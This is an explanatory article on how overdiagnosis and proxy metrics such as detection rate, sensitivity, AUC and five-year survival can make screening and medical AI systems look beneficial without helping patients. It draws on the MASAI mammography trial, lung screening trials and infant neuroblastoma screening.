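# Proxy metrics and overdiagnosis in the evaluation of predictive medical AI

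## What is overdiagnosis, and what does it have to do with medical AI?

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death in the person's lifetime. It comes mostly from screening, the testing of people who feel well. It matters for medical AI because developers usually train predictive systems to find disease and score them on how well they find it, while patients want to live longer or better. Finding disease is then a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the outcome they care about. Better detection often helps patients, but a system's score can also improve while patients gain nothing or come to harm.

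The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden, shows how the problem comes up in practice. In 2021 and 2022 it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading a mammogram, the X-ray used in breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system, Transpara, scored each mammogram for risk, sent only the highest-scoring ones to a second radiologist and marked suspicious spots. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women screened. The number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 against 765), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

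Nobody yet knows whether fewer of these women will die. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of such systems and found no trial that had yet reported on deaths or overdiagnosis. Each of the 76 additional cancers counts toward the 338, whether it would have killed the woman had it not been found early, would have surfaced later and been treated just as well, or would never have troubled her.

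Twenty-three of those 76 were in situ cancers, nearly all of them ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS become invasive cancer, but others never do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, nonetheless interprets the trial's additional cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That may be right, but a cancer that was never going to spread also looks small and node-negative at diagnosis, so these features can't show which interpretation is correct.

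### From undetectable to symptomatic

*Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* uses T0 for the date when a screening test could first detect a cancer and T1 for the date when the cancer first causes symptoms or signs. The period between them is the detectable preclinical phase, and its length is the sojourn time. Screening at a date T2 within this phase brings the diagnosis forward by T1 − T2, the lead time, which alone can make survival figures look better. Slow-growing cancers also spend longer in this phase, so screening is more likely to detect them than fast-growing ones, an effect called length bias.

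T0 depends on the test as much as on the tumour. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* points out that the detectable preclinical state does not exist biologically apart from the screening technology. A sharper scanner, or a model that picks up fainter patterns in the same image, moves T0 earlier and lengthens the detectable preclinical phase without changing anything in the body.

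T1 may never arrive. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, describe growing evidence that some tumours are aggressive, some progress slowly, some stay the same and some regress. This contradicts the assumption on which screening was developed, that cancers progress steadily from small to large to lethal. A tumour needs a blood supply and must escape the immune system to keep growing, and not every tumour manages both. Others grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first, such as a heart attack or a stroke. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, cite autopsy studies suggesting that about 4% of women die with breast cancer but not because of it. They warn that AI might start detecting this unimportant disease.

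Let D be the date on which the person will die of something else. A cancer that screening finds at T2 is overdiagnosed if T2 < D < T1, where T1 is infinite for a tumour that stops growing or regresses. Suppose a mammogram at age 74 finds a tumour that would have produced a lump at 83. If the woman dies of a stroke at 80, the tumour was overdiagnosed. If she lives to 90, the same tumour was a cancer found nine years early. A pathologist can't tell these cases apart from the biopsy slide, because overdiagnosis depends partly on when she dies of something else.

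### False positives, overtreatment and the missing patient

A false positive is a positive test in a person who turns out, on further examination, not to have the condition. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist recalls a woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and these find no cancer. In an overdiagnosed woman, the same tests do find cancer, because her lesion meets what *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* calls "the pathologic definition of cancer". Better follow-up testing therefore rules out false positives but confirms overdiagnoses.

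Papers use the term "over-detection" inconsistently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, use it for false positives and distinguish it from overdiagnosis, while *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* defines overdiagnosis as a kind of "overdetection".

Overdiagnosis usually leads to overtreatment. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) counts both the treatment of overdiagnosed conditions and any treatment that the best evidence shows to have no benefit, however serious the disease, as overtreatment. A doctor can in principle diagnose a condition without treating it, usually through active surveillance, which means repeating the tests and treating only if the disease progresses. But surveillance causes its own anxiety and often ends in treatment anyway. Even without treatment, the diagnosis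 turns a healthy person into a patient and can affect their insurance.

No one can identify which patients were overdiagnosed. Nothing reliably separates harmless cancers from dangerous ones at early diagnosis, so doctors offer treatment to nearly everybody, and Bulliard and Chiolero note that withholding it would often be unethical. Surgery then removes the chance to see how the cancer would have developed. If a woman is well ten years later, no one can tell whether the operation saved her or she never needed it, though she and her surgeon will probably believe it saved her.

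*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups, typically people who had early testing with people who didn't. The estimates vary widely. For breast screening, Freeman and colleagues give a range of 1% to 54% of screen-detected cancers.

### The accuracy measures

The usual measures of a test all come from one small table, shown here for the AI group in MASAI. The figure of 82 cancers missed by screening comes from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and subtraction gives the number of true negatives.

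| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 (true positives) | 772 (false positives) | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 (false negatives) | 51,851 (true negatives) | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 338 of 420, or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 51,851 of 52,623, or 98.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of people testing positive who have the disease, here 338 of 1,110, or 30.5%. The detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 6.4. The reference standard is the method for deciding who had cancer, and therefore which column each woman belongs in. In breast screening, it is the pathologist's report for women who have a biopsy and a period of follow-up for the rest.

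An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a true positive, in the top left cell. If the radiologists miss the same cancer, follow-up finds nothing and the woman counts as a true negative. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 338 cancers were harmless. Had the radiologists not recalled those 20 women, sensitivity would have been 318 of 400, or 79.5%, and positive predictive value 318 of 1,090, or 29.2%. Specificity would have stayed at 98.5%. Detecting the 20 harmless cancers therefore makes the test look slightly better on sensitivity and positive predictive value, and no worse on specificity.

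Most AI systems produce a score, so someone must choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive before the table can be filled in. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids relying on a single cut-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ciurescu and colleagues object that the AUC averages over cut-offs no screening programme would use, and that it does not measure whether finding a cancer earlier changes the woman's outcome.

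Two other measures reflect patient outcomes more directly. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Because it is found outside screening, it can't by definition be an overdiagnosis made at screening, as Freeman and colleagues observe. If a programme finds more cancers and interval cancers then fall, at least some of the additional cancers would have gone on to cause symptoms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported that MASAI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

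Disease-specific mortality is the number of deaths from the disease divided by the number of people in the group, whether diagnosed or not. Diagnosing harmless cancers can't lower this rate, because the denominator already includes everyone.

### How a predictive model comes to affect a patient

Developers start with a large collection of past cases, either images or health records, and give each one a label, which is the recorded answer the model should reproduce. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025), a study in Thailand, took its labels from a database of radiologists' assessments. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) took its labels from health records, using a language model to sort about 54,000 names of malignant conditions into 52 categories of cancer. It then separated patients with a recorded cancer from controls without one, which gave roughly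 38,000 cancer cases and 210,000 controls in one of its two databases.

Training then adjusts the model to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. A common choice for yes-or-no labels is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and p is the probability that the model gives to cancer. For a case with the label "cancer", an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The cost is the same whether the tumour would have killed within two years or sat still for forty, because y is 1 in both cases.

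A predictive system produces a score, and someone has to choose a threshold and decide what happens above it. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each score. In the MASAI trial, a second radiologist also read the examinations that scored 10. The highest-scoring 1% or so were also flagged, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists made the final decision, and they recalled women for only 38.9% of the flagged examinations. A threshold that suits one set of data may also need to change for another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

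Transpara and Google's system are designed to detect disease that is already present. Other systems forecast the chance of a future event in someone who may have no disease. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* compares the two kinds on mammograms, using forecasting models that estimate risk up to five years ahead.

People in the United States can already buy one forecasting test for $249 without a doctor's order. It uses a single mammogram to classify a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer as below 1.7%, between 1.7% and 3%, or above 3%. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who objects that nobody knows whether more accurate prediction improves outcomes for patients. Overdiagnosis also affects how forecasting models are evaluated. If a model is evaluated on predicting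 "a diagnosis of breast cancer within five years", every overdiagnosed cancer in that period counts as an event it should have predicted.

### Where the proxy gets in

Overdiagnosis first enters medical AI through the labels. Developers use biopsy reports and diagnosis codes as labels because they are available in large numbers, but these only record that disease was present. Developers would also like to know whether finding the disease left the patient better off, which no patient's record shows. The choice of cases can also shape what a model finds. Freeman and colleagues give the example of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that often accompany DCIS. A system that detects more of them could shift screening towards disease that is more often harmless.

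Even if the labels describe the tissue perfectly, the score can introduce another proxy. In *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) complained that studies of diagnostic tests usually measure how well a test distinguishes the presence of a disease from its absence, and rarely how well it identifies the stages that matter clinically. Sensitivity and AUC both have this limitation.

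The last stage is the trial, where researchers may use a surrogate endpoint, an outcome available early that stands in for a later one such as death. There are decent reasons for doing this. MASAI needed about 100,000 women just to show that interval cancers were not appreciably more common with AI, and deaths from breast cancer are rarer and come years later. But Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compare today's medical AI, with its focus on diagnosis and prognosis, to the clinical trials of the 1990s, which had come to measure blood values when the question was whether patients lived.

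When biopsy reports supply all three proxies (the label, the reference standard and the trial's endpoint), an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success at every stage, and further testing against the same reports won't reveal the overdiagnosis.

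## How can finding disease earlier improve the figures without helping anyone?

In January 2019 the British health secretary set a target that by 2028, 55,000 more people a year would survive cancer for at least five years after diagnosis. The plan included new screening tests and investment in AI to identify people at high risk. Oke, Brown and colleagues (2023) objected in *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* that the health service could meet the target without improving anything that matters to patients. Five-year survival is the number of people alive five years after their diagnosis, divided by the number diagnosed. Earlier detection can change both numbers even if treatment does nothing.

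### Lead time

If everyone in a group is diagnosed with cancer at 67, when symptoms appear, and dies of it at 70, five-year survival is 0%. If screening instead finds all their cancers at 60, but earlier treatment works no better, they still die at 70, ten years after diagnosis, and five-year survival is 100%. Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) use this example in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* to show how much five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer. The seven years by which screening brings the diagnosis forward are called lead time.

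Lead time also exaggerates real benefits. If a patient is diagnosed at 60 instead of 67 and treatment postpones death from 70 to 71, survival after diagnosis rises from three years to eleven, but the patient lives only one year longer. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, say that screening lowers mortality only if it improves "post-lead-time survival", which starts from the date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Nobody can observe that date once screening has found the cancer, so researchers have to estimate it. Measuring survival from birth sometimes avoids this problem. According to Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*, an Australian specialist did this for Japanese infants screened for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and their survival advantage disappeared.

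Lead time looks like progress to doctors in their own clinics. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* recounts a conversation between the biostatistician Donald Berry and an oncologist. The oncologist remembered that before mammography, breast cancer patients died within five years, whereas now they were coming back in good health after fifteen. Berry replied that lead time could account for the whole difference.

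The same confusion can lead people to misjudge whether an early diagnosis would have prevented a death. Suppose a man learns in 2020 that he has a cancer that has already spread, and dies in 2022. His family may see that five-year survival for early-stage cancer is 91% and conclude that an early diagnosis would almost certainly have saved him. Downey (2025) points out in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* that if the cancer took ten years to spread, an early diagnosis would have had to come in 2010. The family would then need the fifteen-year survival rate to estimate his chance of being alive in 2025.

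### Length bias

A screening test can only find tumours that are in their detectable preclinical phase on the day of the test. A tumour that spends five years in this phase is five times as likely to be there on that day as one that spends a single year. If f(t) is the distribution of the phase's length t among all tumours, then the distribution among tumours found at one screen is

g(t) = t · f(t) / E[t],

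where E[t] is the average length among all tumours, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Asymptotic behavior of the unconditional NPMLE of the length-biased survivor function* gives this formula for surveys that sample patients at one moment. It assumes that new cases start at a steady rate. The effect isn't peculiar to medicine: *Size bias for one and all* (2013) describes it in the sampling of fibres, where a pincer misses short fibres more often than long ones.

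Suppose 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones become detectable each year, and the fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after five. On any day, 100 fast tumours and 500 slow ones are detectable. A perfect one-off screen would find all 600, so only a sixth of the tumours it found would be fast, even though half of all tumours are. The average detectable phase is 3 years among all tumours and 4.3 years among the ones found.

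Suppose that no treatment can change the outcome of these tumours. Five years after symptoms appear, or would have appeared, 30% of people with fast tumours and 90% of people with slow ones are alive. Counting from that date removes lead time from the comparison. Without screening, survival is 60%. Among the 600 people with screen-detected tumours, 30 with fast tumours and 450 with slow ones are alive, which is 480 people, or 80%. Screening has changed nobody's outcome. Survival is higher because the group it detected includes a larger share of people with slow tumours, who were more likely to survive anyway.

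Comparing screen-detected cancers with interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screens, makes the gap wider still. If the next screen comes two years later, 100 interval cancers appear before it. All of them are fast, so survival is 30%, against 80% for the cancers that screening found. The second screen finds 100 fast tumours but only 200 slow ones, because the first screen already found the slow tumours that had accumulated. Length bias is therefore strongest when a population first has a test, or first has a more sensitive one.

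These effects seem to explain much of the survival gap in real data. *Explaining the difference in prognosis between screen-detected and symptomatic breast cancers* followed 19,411 women in the West Midlands of England for ten years. Women with screen-detected cancers survived much better, but less than one percentage point of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for lead time, tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes. The screen-detected tumours may have been small because screening caught them in time, or because they were slow-growing. The adjustment treats both cases alike, so the result doesn't prove that screening did nothing.

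### Adding harmless cancers

*An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* calls overdiagnosis "the extreme form of length bias", because a harmless tumour may stay detectable for the rest of a person's life. But Welch and Black (2010) point out that even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if a test finds it when it is tiny, or in someone who has little time left to live.

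Wegwarth and colleagues use an example to show how detecting harmless cancers raises the survival rate. Without screening, doctors diagnose 1,000 people with progressive cancer after symptoms appear, and 400 of them are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. Screening also finds 2,000 people whose cancers would never have progressed, all of whom are alive after five years. The survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000), although 600 people die in both cases.

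More generally, if N people have progressive cancer with survival rate S, and screening adds H harmless cases, the survival rate becomes (S·N + H) / (N + H), which rises with every harmless case. The National Cancer Institute notes that the effect is usually less extreme in practice than in the 2,000-case example. Adding 100 harmless cancers to the same 1,000 progressive ones would raise survival from 40% to about 45%.

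The formula can also be used in reverse, to get from the published survival rate to the rate among people who needed treatment. Suppose 91 of 100 people with early-stage cancer are alive after five years. If 50 of the 100 would have lived that long without treatment, then 41 of the other 50 survived with it, which gives Downey's figure of 82%. If 80 would have lived that long anyway, the same published rate of 91% means that 11 of the other 20 survived with treatment, or 55%.

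A table of survival by stage can mislead even if it includes no harmless cancers. Downey simulated a cancer that passes through local, regional and distant stages, spending about six years in each, and set the effect of treatment to zero. Five-year survival was 95% for people diagnosed at the local stage, 72% at the regional stage and 17% at the distant stage. The American figures for colon cancer are 91%, 74% and 16%. Survival by stage would thus look much the same whether or not early treatment worked. Downey isn't suggesting that colon cancer treatment is useless, and admits that a model with seven adjustable numbers ought to fit a table this small.

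Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Oke and colleagues report that five-year survival for thyroid cancer is 87% in the United Kingdom and 98% in the United States, although the death rate is slightly lower in the United Kingdom (2.4 against 3.0 per million). During his presidential campaign in 2007, Rudy Giuliani said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and would have been 44% in England. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the gap to prostate screening, which was available in the United States but not in Britain.

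Survival figures are useful in a randomised trial of a treatment, because every patient already has the diagnosis when the trial begins and survival is measured from the same point in both groups. National trends in survival also carry some information. Earlier researchers had found little correlation between changes in five-year survival and changes in mortality across types of cancer. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* repeated the comparison with American and Australian data and found a strong correlation after controlling for growth in the number of diagnoses. Some of the long rise in survival therefore reflects real progress, but survival figures alone can't show how much.

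Many doctors don't make these distinctions. Wegwarth and colleagues asked 412 American primary care physicians about two hypothetical tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the physicians said they would definitely recommend it. The other reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and 23% said they would definitely recommend it. Both sets of figures came from prostate cancer. The study also found that 47% of the physicians thought that finding more cancers in screened than in unscreened people proves that screening saves lives.

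### Stage migration

Better scans can raise survival rates at every stage of a disease just by moving patients from one stage to another. Suppose doctors class 100 patients as early-stage, of whom 80 survive, and 100 as late-stage, of whom 20 survive. A new scanner then reveals small metastases in 20 of the early-stage patients, 8 of whom survive, and doctors reclassify all 20 as late-stage. Survival rises from 80% to 90% in the early-stage group and from 20% to about 23% in the late-stage group, although the total number of survivors is still 100.

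| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage survival | 80 of 100 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Late-stage survival | 20 of 100 (20%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |
| Overall survival | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, named this effect after the American comedian, who supposedly joked that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. They compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had better six-month survival at every stage, but they had also had many new kinds of scan. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not change, survival was similar in the two periods. Six-month survival had also risen for the patients as a whole. Stage migration can't cause that,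 because moving patients between stages doesn't change overall survival. Lead time can, and the later patients had entered the count at a more favourable point in their disease.

*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* describes how survival figures can improve without a scanner and without benefiting anyone. Surgeons who examine more lymph nodes find more hidden spread, which raises the survival figures for both their node-negative and their node-positive patients. An AI system that spots small metastases would have the same effect, so a hospital that adopted one could report better results at each stage the following year.

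### Sensitivity, detection rate and predictive value

Developers of medical AI report accuracy more often than survival, and because detecting harmless cancers improves accuracy figures, a useless system can look as good as a useful one. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and recalls 400. It finds 80 cancers, and another 20 are diagnosed between screening rounds (interval cancers), so its sensitivity is 80%. The programme is choosing between two AI systems. System A finds the same 80 cancers plus 25 harmless ones. System B finds the same 80 plus 5 of the 20 interval cancers. Neither adds any false positives.

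| | Current programme | System A (25 harmless cancers added) | System B (5 missed cancers added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 80 | 105 | 85 |
| Interval cancers | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| False positives | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| Detection rate per 1,000 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 20.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |

System A can't help anyone and will lead to 25 women getting treatment they don't need. But it has a higher detection rate and positive predictive value than System B, and its sensitivity is only one point lower. If it found 33 harmless cancers instead of 25, its sensitivity would match System B's. Specificity is 96.8% in all three columns. The number of interval cancers is the only figure in the table which shows that System B is finding disease that would have caused symptoms and System A is not.

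Counting precancerous lesions can inflate a screening programme's sensitivity further. Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, found 20 measures of detection in documents from European cervical and bowel screening programmes. One of them divides all the lesions found at screening, including precancerous ones, by those lesions plus interval cancers. A missed precancerous lesion usually causes no symptoms, so it isn't counted in the denominator unless it turns into cancer before the next screen. If the imaginary programme above had also found 300 precancerous lesions, its sensitivity on this measure would be 380 of 400, or 95%, however many precancerous lesions it had missed.

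### The area under the curve

If a share q of the cancers in a test set are harmless, the AUC is a weighted average of how well the model ranks each kind of cancer above the cases without cancer:

AUC = (1 − q) · AUC(progressive) + q · AUC(harmless).

Harmless cancers can raise or lower the overall AUC, depending on how easily the model detects them. For example, a test set might contain 100 progressive cancers and 25 harmless ones, so that q, the harmless share, is 0.2. Suppose the model's AUC is 0.88 on the progressive cancers. If the harmless ones are easy to see and its AUC on them is 0.98, the overall AUC is 0.90. If they are hard to see and its AUC on them is 0.60, the overall AUC is 0.82.

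The second case gives developers a bad incentive. Suppose a new version of the model raises the AUC for faint harmless cancers from 0.60 to 0.95 but lowers the AUC for progressive ones from 0.88 to 0.84. The overall AUC rises from 0.82 to 0.86, so anyone choosing by that figure would pick the version that is slightly worse at finding dangerous cancers.

The choice of cases can make a test look better than it is, even when none of the cases are harmless. Lei and colleagues note that screening tests tend to be more sensitive to more developed disease. Etzioni, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Measures in Studies of Cancer Early Detection Biomarkers*, simulated the usual stages of research on a new cancer marker. Studies of patients who already had a clinical diagnosis generally overestimated how well the marker would detect preclinical cancer. Studies of stored samples taken shortly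 before diagnosis also gave overestimates, while samples taken earlier could give underestimates.

### Testing more often

Frequent testing gives a programme more chances to find harmless disease. Suppose a harmless tumour is detectable for six years before it regresses, and each test has a 40% chance of finding it. Testing every three years gives two chances, and the probability that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Annual testing gives six chances, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. (This treats the tests as independent. A tumour that is hard to see one year will often be hard to see the next, so the real increase would be smaller.)

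Screening more often lowers the interval cancer rate even if the test is worthless, because each interval is shorter. If a test never finds anything and 2 women per 1,000 develop symptoms of breast cancer each year, there will be 4 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened when screens are two years apart, and 2 when they are one year apart. Switching to yearly screening therefore halves the rate, although the same 4 women per 1,000 still fall ill over any two years.

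In a study of bowel screening in Florence, the test's estimated sensitivity fell as follow-up lengthened. The programme found 65 cancers by testing stool for blood. Six more cancers surfaced within a year of a negative test, and a total of 16 within two years. According to *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District*, the usual formula, which divides screen-detected cancers by screen-detected plus interval cancers, gives the same test in the same people a sensitivity of about 92% at one year and 80% at two.

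The researchers preferred a different method, which compares the number of interval cancers with the number of cancers expected in the same period without screening. If 50 cancers would be expected without screening and 10 interval cancers appear, sensitivity is 80%. The Florence figures were lower by this method, at about 83% and 72%. The calculation leaves out cancers found at screening, so overdiagnosis can't inflate the estimate. The method assumes that people who attend screening have the same underlying risk of cancer as people who don't, which the researchers could not check.

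Lange, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Test sensitivity in a prospective cancer screening program*, worked out when the usual formula for sensitivity goes wrong. True sensitivity is the chance that the test is positive if cancer is present. The usual formula gives what they call "empirical sensitivity", the share of known cancers that the test found. Fred Hutch's *Digging into the math 'behind the screens' of cancer surveillance* (2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary blood test for ovarian cancer. Among 1,000 people, 50 have the disease. The test finds 25 of them, and 15 more develop symptoms before the next screen two years later. True sensitivity is 25 of 50, or 50%, but empirical sensitivity is 25 of 40, or 62.5%. It leaves out the other 10 people because the test missed their cancers and they don't have symptoms yet.

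A shorter interval leaves more of these silent cancers out of the count. Lange and colleagues found that empirical sensitivity tends to be too high when the interval is short compared with the average sojourn time, unless true sensitivity is high. For digital mammography in the United States, they calculated that an empirical sensitivity of 0.87 corresponds to a true sensitivity of 0.82 if the average sojourn time is 3.6 years. More recent estimates of the sojourn time are longer, and Fred Hutch reports that with those estimates, true sensitivity could be as low as 0.58.

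That range is wide, and screening data alone may not narrow it much, because once screening finds a tumour, nobody can see how long it would have taken to cause symptoms. *How well can sensitivity and sojourn time be estimated* (2020) analysed screening data and found a correlation of −0.83 between its estimates of the two quantities. A sensitive test combined with a short sojourn time explains such data about as well as a less sensitive test combined with a long one.

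Frequent testing may still be useful. In the example of fast and slow tumours, screening every two years lets half of the fast tumours surface between screens, while screening every year would catch nearly all of them. *Are international differences in breast cancer survival between Australia and the UK* makes the similar point that a two-year interval finds more slow-growing tumours than a three-year one, but also finds more aggressive tumours, and finds them earlier. But a fall in interval cancers doesn't show whether treating those aggressive tumours earlier prevents deaths.

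### Deaths per person randomised

None of these mechanisms can produce a spurious fall in deaths from the disease per person randomised. A trial randomly assigns people to screening or usual care, follows both groups from that date, and counts every death from the disease, including deaths among people who never turned up for screening. The number of people each death count is divided by is therefore fixed before anyone is tested.

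Lead time does not affect the death rate in a randomised screening trial, because follow-up starts at randomisation rather than at diagnosis. A death at 70 counts the same whether the cancer was found at 60 or 67. Finding harmless cancers changes neither the number of deaths nor the number of people in each group. Stage migration changes a patient's recorded stage but not whether the patient dies. The trial avoids length bias because randomisation gives both groups about the same mix of fast and slow tumours, and because it also counts deaths from tumours that screening missed.

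The National Lung Screening Trial in the United States shows how much the denominator matters. It assigned about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three annual rounds of either low-dose CT scans or chest X-rays. Guessous and Cornuz (2015), in *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?*, give the results after a median of 6.5 years:

| | CT scans | Chest X-rays | Relative reduction |
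|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 26,722 | 26,732 | |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 1,060 | 941 | |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 356 | 443 | |
| Deaths per person diagnosed | 34% | 47% | 29% |
| Deaths per person randomised | 1.3% | 1.7% | 20% |

CT screening did prevent deaths here. But dividing deaths by diagnoses would have exaggerated the benefit by almost half, because the CT group had 119 more diagnoses.

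For the same reason, diagnosing harmless cancers early doesn't affect the number of late-stage cancers per person randomised, though that number can fall without any fall in deaths. Deaths from the disease can be miscounted, because someone has to decide what each person died of. If a man dies from complications of surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed him, his death may not count as a cancer death. Counting deaths from all causes avoids this problem, but one type of cancer causes such a small share of them that Oke and colleagues think a trial would need to follow hundreds of thousands of people for a decade or more. They note that trials of screening for lung, bowel and prostate cancer have reduced deaths from the target cancer without affecting deaths overall, which could reflect harm from screening and treatment, people dying of other things instead, or chance. In the American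 lung trial, however, deaths from all causes did fall, from 1,998 to 1,877.

Mortality also leaves out the harm that overdiagnosis does to people who survive it. The lung trial's death rates would be the same whether all 119 additional cancers had been dangerous or none had.

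## How do we know that screening has overdiagnosed people?

Researchers detect overdiagnosis by comparing the number of cancers diagnosed in large screened and unscreened groups. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the screened group will have more at first and fewer later, because screening has already found some of the later cancers. After enough time, the two totals should match. If the screened group still has more, some of its cancers would never have been diagnosed without screening. The clearest evidence of this kind comes from screening for a childhood cancer.

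### Neuroblastoma in infants

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve cells. In *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, Woods (2021) explains why it looked ideal for screening. About 90% of children who fall ill with it have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and doctors cure about 90% of those diagnosed before 18 months. For children diagnosed between ages one and four, *Testing Treatments* puts five-year survival at around 55%. The test was also cheap because a laboratory could run it on a blot from a wet nappy.

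Kyoto began screening infants for neuroblastoma in 1973, and Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. Of 337 infants diagnosed in the first three years of the national programme, 97% were alive in 1990. Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis can all produce such figures, so researchers in Canada and Germany compared screened and unscreened populations.

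Quebec offered the test at three weeks and six months to all 476,603 children born there in the five years from May 1989. *Screening for neuroblastoma is ineffective in reducing the incidence of unfavourable advanced stage disease* (Woods, Tuchman and colleagues, 1997) compared them with children in places that did not screen. Doctors in Quebec diagnosed 118 cases, 2.17 times the 54.5 expected from rates in the unscreened populations. In the first year of life, they diagnosed 2.85 times as many as expected. If screening had only brought diagnoses forward, fewer children should have been diagnosed after their first birthday, but the number did not drop.

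Screening found only 43 of the 118 cases. The other 75 exceed the 54.5 expected, so overdiagnosis by the urine test can't explain the whole excess. The province had advertised the programme heavily, which may have made parents and doctors look harder for tumours. Chance may also have contributed.

By the age of nine, 4.8 per 100,000 of the Quebec children had died of neuroblastoma, compared with between 3.3 and 5.3 in the unscreened populations. With so few deaths, the Quebec data alone could not rule out a useful benefit. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* gives Quebec's death rate as 1.11 times Ontario's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.92.

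The larger German trial offered the test to about 2.6 million one-year-olds in six of the country's 16 states and used the other ten states as controls. About 61% of families accepted. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reported that screening found 149 cases, or about 10 per 100,000 children tested, and estimated that 7 per 100,000 were overdiagnosed. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the children diagnosed through screening had nothing to gain from it.

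*Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results, two decades after the programme ended. The screening states had 13.4 cases per 100,000 births and the control states had 9.3. All the additional cases were at stages 1 to 3. Stage 4 disease, which has spread to distant parts of the body, was no less common in the screening states. Deaths from neuroblastoma were 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screening states and 3.8 in the control states, a difference well within the range of chance. Among children born after the programme, the rate of cases fell back to 8.1 per 100,000.

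Woods attributes the failure to the tumours' biology. Nearly all the tumours screening found were of a mild type that would have regressed or responded to light treatment. The lethal ones grew too fast for screening to catch, didn't release the chemicals into the urine, or resisted treatment even when small.

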